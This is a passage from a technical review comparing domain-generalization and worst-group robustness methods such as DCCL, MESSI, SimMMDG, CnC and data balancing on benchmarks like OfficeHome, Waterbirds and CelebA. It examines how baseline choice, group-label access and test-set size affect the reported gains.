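DCCL also uses stronger image alterations than the baselines, but this did not put ERM at a disadvantage on OfficeHome. ERM scored 66.5% without alterations, 67.6% with the standard ones and 66.8% with the stronger ones, so the comparison uses ERM's best result. DCCL scored 71.7% even without alterations.

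Wei and colleagues report their largest gain on Camelyon, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. Average accuracy was 88.7% with ERM, 91.2% with PCL and 96.7% with DCCL, and worst-case accuracy was 68.3%, 75.5% and 90.9% respectively. They do not list SWAD for this dataset, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from weight averaging. On iWildCam, a larger set of camera-trap photographs, DCCL improved the F1 score (which combines precision and the share of true cases found) by only 1.4 points, and PCL scored below ERM.

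### How far the baseline moves

On DomainNet, Nguyen and colleagues report 41.6% for ERM with a ResNet-50, while Wei and colleagues list 44.0%. SelfReg's 42.8% is 1.2 points above the first figure and 1.2 below the second. Both papers follow DomainBed's procedure, but training length may explain part of the difference between their ERM results, since Wei and colleagues train for 15,000 steps on DomainNet and 5,000 elsewhere.

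Changing the encoder affects the baseline more. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with DeiT-S/16, a small vision transformer, ERM rose from 66.6% to 72.2% on OfficeHome and from 41.6% to 47.3% on DomainNet. Both gains are close to DCCL's 5.9-point gain over ERM on OfficeHome. On TerraIncognita, however, ERM fell from 47.2% to 42.0%.

Their paper also tests class alignment with the architecture held fixed, which is rare. Their network, MESSI, has six small expert networks on top of the transformer and a router that weights each expert's contribution for each image. Like the losses in SelfReg and DCCL, its alignment loss pulls each class together across domains, but it does so without negatives, by reducing the distance between the class's features in two domains.

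| Version, same architecture | PACS (%) |
|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 89.1 |
| Align every class across all domains | 87.1 |
| Align randomly chosen pairs | 87.0 |
| Align pairs chosen by the router | 89.0 |
| Router's pairs, with two penalties on the routing | 90.9 |

Applying the alignment loss across all domains lowered accuracy by two points. Nguyen and colleagues argue that such a loss removes useful features that are stable in only some of the domains. Aligning only the pairs chosen by the router gave no gain either, until they added penalties that make the routing more decisive and spread images evenly over the experts. The architecture accounts for 2.9 of the 4.7 points that MESSI gains over ERM with the same transformer.

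### Video, sound and text

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated the DomainBed comparison for models that combine several kinds of input. Their benchmark compares nine methods, including ERM, on six datasets for action recognition, motor fault diagnosis and sentiment analysis. For each method and dataset, they tried the default settings and ten random ones, chose the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the training domains, and retrained the model using those settings with two more random seeds. In total, they trained 7,402 networks.

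One of the nine, SimMMDG, uses the supervised contrastive loss. It splits the features of each input type into a part shared across input types and a part specific to that type, and applies the loss to the shared part. It also learns to translate between input types, so its results do not show the effect of the contrastive loss alone. The last column of the table gives an upper reference, a model trained on the test domain itself.

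| Accuracy (%) | ERM | SimMMDG | Best method | Trained on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens (cooking videos) | 63.0 | 68.1 | 68.1 | 74.5 |
| HAC (humans, animals, cartoons) | 67.9 | 69.4 | 71.4 | 91.7 |
| HUST Motor (vibration and sound) | 69.9 | 73.8 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment analysis | 65.6 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

The first two rows combine video, sound and optical flow (the motion between frames). Dong and colleagues also tested each pair of these inputs. SimMMDG beat ERM in all eight action-recognition comparisons, by 1.2 to 5.4 points. Its mean gain over all ten comparisons is 2.5 points.

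Dong and colleagues describe the gains over ERM as marginal. That description fits sentiment analysis, where the best method gains one point, but not EPIC-Kitchens, where the best gains five, or HUST Motor, where the best gains eight. Their finding that no method is best on every task has stronger support. MBCD, a distillation method, is the best in three of the eight action-recognition comparisons but scores below ERM on HUST Motor. A gain on one task is therefore weak evidence that a method will gain on another.

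### One Waterbirds result, several gains

Worst-group accuracy has the same problem, with a wider spread. CnC's published result on Waterbirds is 88.5%, but its gain over ERM depends on which paper supplies the ERM figure. The most recent of these figures is from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026).

| ERM, worst group (%) | Source of the ERM figure | CnC's gain (points) |
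|---|---|---|
| 62.6 | Zhang and colleagues | 25.9 |
| 72.6 | Liu and colleagues | 15.9 |
| 74.9 | Kirichenko and colleagues | 13.6 |
| 81.2 | Fazla and Hashemi, classes weighted equally | 7.3 |

The 62.6% comes from the paper that introduced CnC, so that baseline shares most of CnC's training set-up. The other figures show that ordinary training can do much better. Liu and colleagues tuned ERM with validation group labels, as Zhang and colleagues did for CnC, which makes 15.9 points a fairer estimate of the gain. Weighting both classes equally requires no group labels and reduces the estimate to 7.3 points, although the baseline in that row may also differ in other training choices.

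The baselines vary similarly on CelebA. CnC's 88.8% is 41.1 points above Zhang and colleagues' ERM figure, but only 21.4 points above the 67.4% that Zhao and colleagues measured for ordinary training of their vision transformer, with the checkpoint chosen by worst-group validation accuracy. On coloured digits with a 99.5% correlation, the baseline ranges from zero in Zhang and colleagues' paper to 56.6% with equal class weights in Fazla and Hashemi's.

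Li and colleagues report in their abstract that NSF improves worst-group accuracy by more than 20% over ERM across their benchmarks, but the size of such a gain can depend on the choice of ERM baseline. On Waterbirds, NSF reaches 91.1%, which is 18.5 points above their ERM baseline of 72.6% but only about 10 points above class-balanced ERM.

Many papers copy earlier results instead of rerunning the methods. Zhao and colleagues took CnC's 88.5% from the original paper and compared it with results from their own transformer, which already reached 75.0% with ordinary training. Copying makes it impossible to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the encoder and the training schedule, though it saves compute and avoids the suspicion that a competing method was tuned badly.

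### Controlled comparisons and balanced data

Yang and colleagues' *Change is Hard* is the closest counterpart to DomainBed for subpopulation shift. They ran 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, using the same tuning procedure throughout. The algorithms improved on ERM mainly under spurious correlations and class imbalance. They helped little with attribute imbalance, and not at all when some attribute values were missing from training. As in DomainBed, none of the algorithms uses a contrastive or prototype loss. The study is therefore evidence that methods can beat ERM on Waterbirds and CelebA, but not that doing so requires a loss on the features.

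The simplest alternative is to change the proportions of the training data. *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (Idrissi et al., 2022) compared specialised methods with four baselines: weighting the classes or the groups equally, and discarding examples until the classes or the groups are the same size. These baselines were competitive with the best methods of the time, trained faster and had no extra settings to tune. The paper also found that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

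Later experiments have mostly confirmed that balancing is a strong baseline. Fazla and Hashemi trained ordinary networks on four datasets, including MetaShift and UrbanCars-B, a set of car images with a spurious background. The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy:

| Training data | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, classes balanced | 81.2 / 98.0 | 56.6 / 76.0 | 73.2 / 87.3 | 66.0 / 83.3 |
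| All, groups balanced | 90.0 / 98.2 | 81.5 / 91.8 | 75.7 / 88.5 | 74.5 / 87.2 |
| Random 10% | 62.2 / 96.7 | 1.8 / 24.8 | 66.0 / 81.8 | 51.1 / 76.1 |
| Group-balanced 10% | 92.7 / 93.7 | 71.7 / 87.6 | 70.1 / 81.1 | 84.0 / 86.6 |

With true group labels, CnC reached 90.1% on Waterbirds and 80.6% on the coloured digits. Ordinary training with balanced groups reached 90.0% and 81.5%, so the contrastive loss has no visible advantage on these two datasets when both methods use group labels. On CelebA, however, CnC with true labels reached 89.2%, while sampling the groups equally reached 83.3% in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. These comparisons all use results from different papers and could change if one team ran both methods.

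Discarding data helps on some datasets and hurts on others. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, training on a balanced tenth of the data gives higher worst-group accuracy than training on the full set with balanced groups, probably because it removes most of the evidence for the shortcut. It gives lower worst-group accuracy on MetaShift, which has only 3,499 images in total. Accuracy also falls on the coloured digits, where the result varies by nearly 14 points between runs.

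### Choosing a small training set without group labels

Fazla and Hashemi's own method selects such a subset without knowing the groups. It has no loss on the features and ends with ordinary class-balanced training, which makes it a useful comparison for CnC. The selection works as follows:

1. Train a first network to rely on the shortcut. After each epoch, every example receives the weight $\exp(-\ell/m)$, where $\ell$ is its loss and $m$ the median loss. An example with no loss has weight 1, one at the median has 0.37 and one at twice the median has 0.14.
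2. Freeze this network and train a second one whose class scores are added to the logarithm of the first network's probabilities.
3. Average each example's loss over training, separately for the two networks. The first average measures how hard the spurious feature is, and the second how hard the core feature is.
4. Cluster the examples by their losses in the first network. Take the high-loss cluster first, then fill the remaining places from the other cluster.

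Suppose that in step 2 the first network gives a waterbird on water a 99% probability of being a waterbird. The combined score then already favours the correct class by $\log(0.99/0.01) \approx 4.6$, so the second network has little left to learn from that image. If the first network gives a waterbird on land only a 1% probability of being a waterbird, the second network has to overcome a deficit of 4.6, which pushes it to learn features of the bird.

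When the subset is small, step 4 fills the remaining places with images spread evenly across the range of core difficulty, because taking only the easiest images would leave too little variety. On Waterbirds, 10% of the training set is 479 images. If the first network identifies all 240 conflicting images, they make up half of the subset, compared with 5% of the full training set.

The method depends on the network learning the shortcut first. For a simplified model of training, Fazla and Hashemi prove that conflicting examples start with above-chance losses and aligned ones with below-chance losses when

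$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1) > \beta^c$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$ is the share of aligned examples. At $\alpha=0.95$, the background has to be at least 1.11 times as strong as the bird. The methods that infer groups from early mistakes rely on the same kind of condition.

Fazla and Hashemi checked the scores by comparing them with losses from networks trained on birds without backgrounds. For the 100 images with the highest core difficulty, the cosine similarity was 0.918. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because losses are always positive and two unrelated lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity. For two lists of independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is about 0.75.

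The final accuracies are more convincing. Fazla and Hashemi report worst-group accuracies of 91.9% on Waterbirds, 83.4% on the coloured digits, 79.4% on MetaShift and 84.3% on UrbanCars-B. They give the gain over ERM on Waterbirds as 11.33% in one place and 10.44% in another, but the accuracies in their table differ by 10.8 points. All three figures are smaller than CnC's published gain, although their final accuracy on Waterbirds is 3.4 points higher than CnC's.

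Relative error reduction gives a different ranking again. The subset cuts worst-group error by 57% relative to its own baseline, from 18.9% to 8.1%. CnC cuts it by 69% relative to the baseline in its own paper and by 58% relative to the baseline reported by Liu and colleagues.

Training on the 10% of images with the largest prediction errors early in training is a much cruder method, but it gave 88.1% on Waterbirds, almost the same as CnC. On MetaShift and UrbanCars-B, it gave 35.2% and 28.5%, far below ERM. Results on Waterbirds alone are therefore poor evidence for a method, whether or not it has a contrastive loss.

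### Comparisons at equal label access

The next table compares the main methods, including Zhao and colleagues' D2CP, by their access to group labels. D2CP belongs with the methods that use validation groups for tuning because Zhao and colleagues choose its checkpoint by worst-group validation accuracy, although they list it as needing no group information.

| Group labels | Method | Contrastive or prototype loss | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) |
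|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | XRM + group DRO | no | 88.1 | 89.1 |
| None | CHORD | no | 93.1 | 89.1 |
| None | Selected 10% subset | no | 91.9 | – |
| None | PruSC | yes | 82.5 | 89.7 |
| Validation, for tuning | JTT | no | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Validation, for tuning | D2CP | no | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| Validation, for tuning | CnC | yes | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Validation, for fitting | DFR | no | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Validation, for fitting | ProME | yes | 93.1 | 89.3 |
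| Validation, for fitting | DPE | yes | 94.1 | 90.3 |
| Training | Equal sampling of groups | no | 88.0 | 83.3 |
| Training | Group DRO | no | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Training | CnC, true groups | yes | 90.1 | 89.2 |

CnC's 7.7-point lead over JTT on CelebA is the clearest advantage for a feature loss. D2CP does better than CnC on both datasets but uses a larger encoder. Among methods that fit parameters to validation groups, DPE leads DFR by 1.2 and 2.0 points. With training group labels, CnC and group DRO perform about equally well. Among the methods without group labels, PruSC has the highest accuracy on CelebA and the lowest on Waterbirds.

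The test sets are too small to rank methods whose scores are this close. The worst group on Waterbirds usually has 642 test images, which gives a standard error of about 1.3 points at 88.5% accuracy. The CelebA test set contains 180 blond men, so the standard error is about 2.3 points and one image changes the result by 0.6 points. DPE's 2.0-point lead over DFR on CelebA corresponds to fewer than four images. Averaging several training runs does not remove this error, because every run is evaluated on the same test images.

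### What the gain costs

Most of these methods improve accuracy on the worst group but lower average accuracy. On Waterbirds, average accuracy falls from 97.3% to 90.9% with CnC and from 98.0% to 92.8% with the selected subset. On data with the same group proportions as the training data, CnC makes more than three times as many errors as ERM.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common the conflicting examples will be. Suppose ERM classifies 99% of the aligned birds and 65% of the conflicting ones correctly, which gives the 97.3% average, and CnC classifies 91% of both correctly. ERM then makes fewer total errors if less than about 24% of birds appear on the unusual background, and CnC makes fewer if the share is higher. A user who cares about the worst group for its own sake, for instance because it consists of particular patients, may still prefer CnC below that share.

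Worst-group accuracy can improve without a loss of average accuracy. On Waterbirds, ordinary training with balanced groups raised worst-group accuracy to 90.0% while keeping the average at 98.2%, but this method needs a group label for every training image.

The extra computation varies widely. In Wei and colleagues' measurements, a DCCL training step takes 7% longer than an ERM step and uses 14% more memory, while a PCL step takes 22% longer and uses 29% more. MESSI takes about 12 times as long to train as ERM with a ResNet-50, mostly because of its alignment loss. A faster version takes about four times as long as ERM and reaches 89.3% on PACS, hardly more than the same architecture without alignment. CnC needs one extra network. The subset method needs two, but later models can reuse the subset and train on a tenth of the data.

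Tuning these losses multiplies the compute they need. Wei and colleagues searched four weights for the contrastive loss and three for the transformation loss, or 12 combinations if they tried them all. The search may not have been necessary on OfficeHome, where accuracy stayed between 73.1% and 73.5% for every weight they list. Methods that target worst-group accuracy are more sensitive to tuning, since JTT and LfF dropped sharply without validation group labels.

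Yang and colleagues' alternative is to choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class, which requires no group labels. But this works best when the validation data contain enough conflicting examples. Suppose one model correctly classifies 99% of waterbirds on water and 60% of waterbirds on land, and another correctly classifies 90% and 88%. If the validation set has balanced backgrounds, their accuracies on waterbirds are 79.5% and 89.0%, and the rule picks the more robust model. If the validation set has the training proportions, the accuracies are 97.1% and 89.9%, and the rule picks the model that relies on the shortcut.
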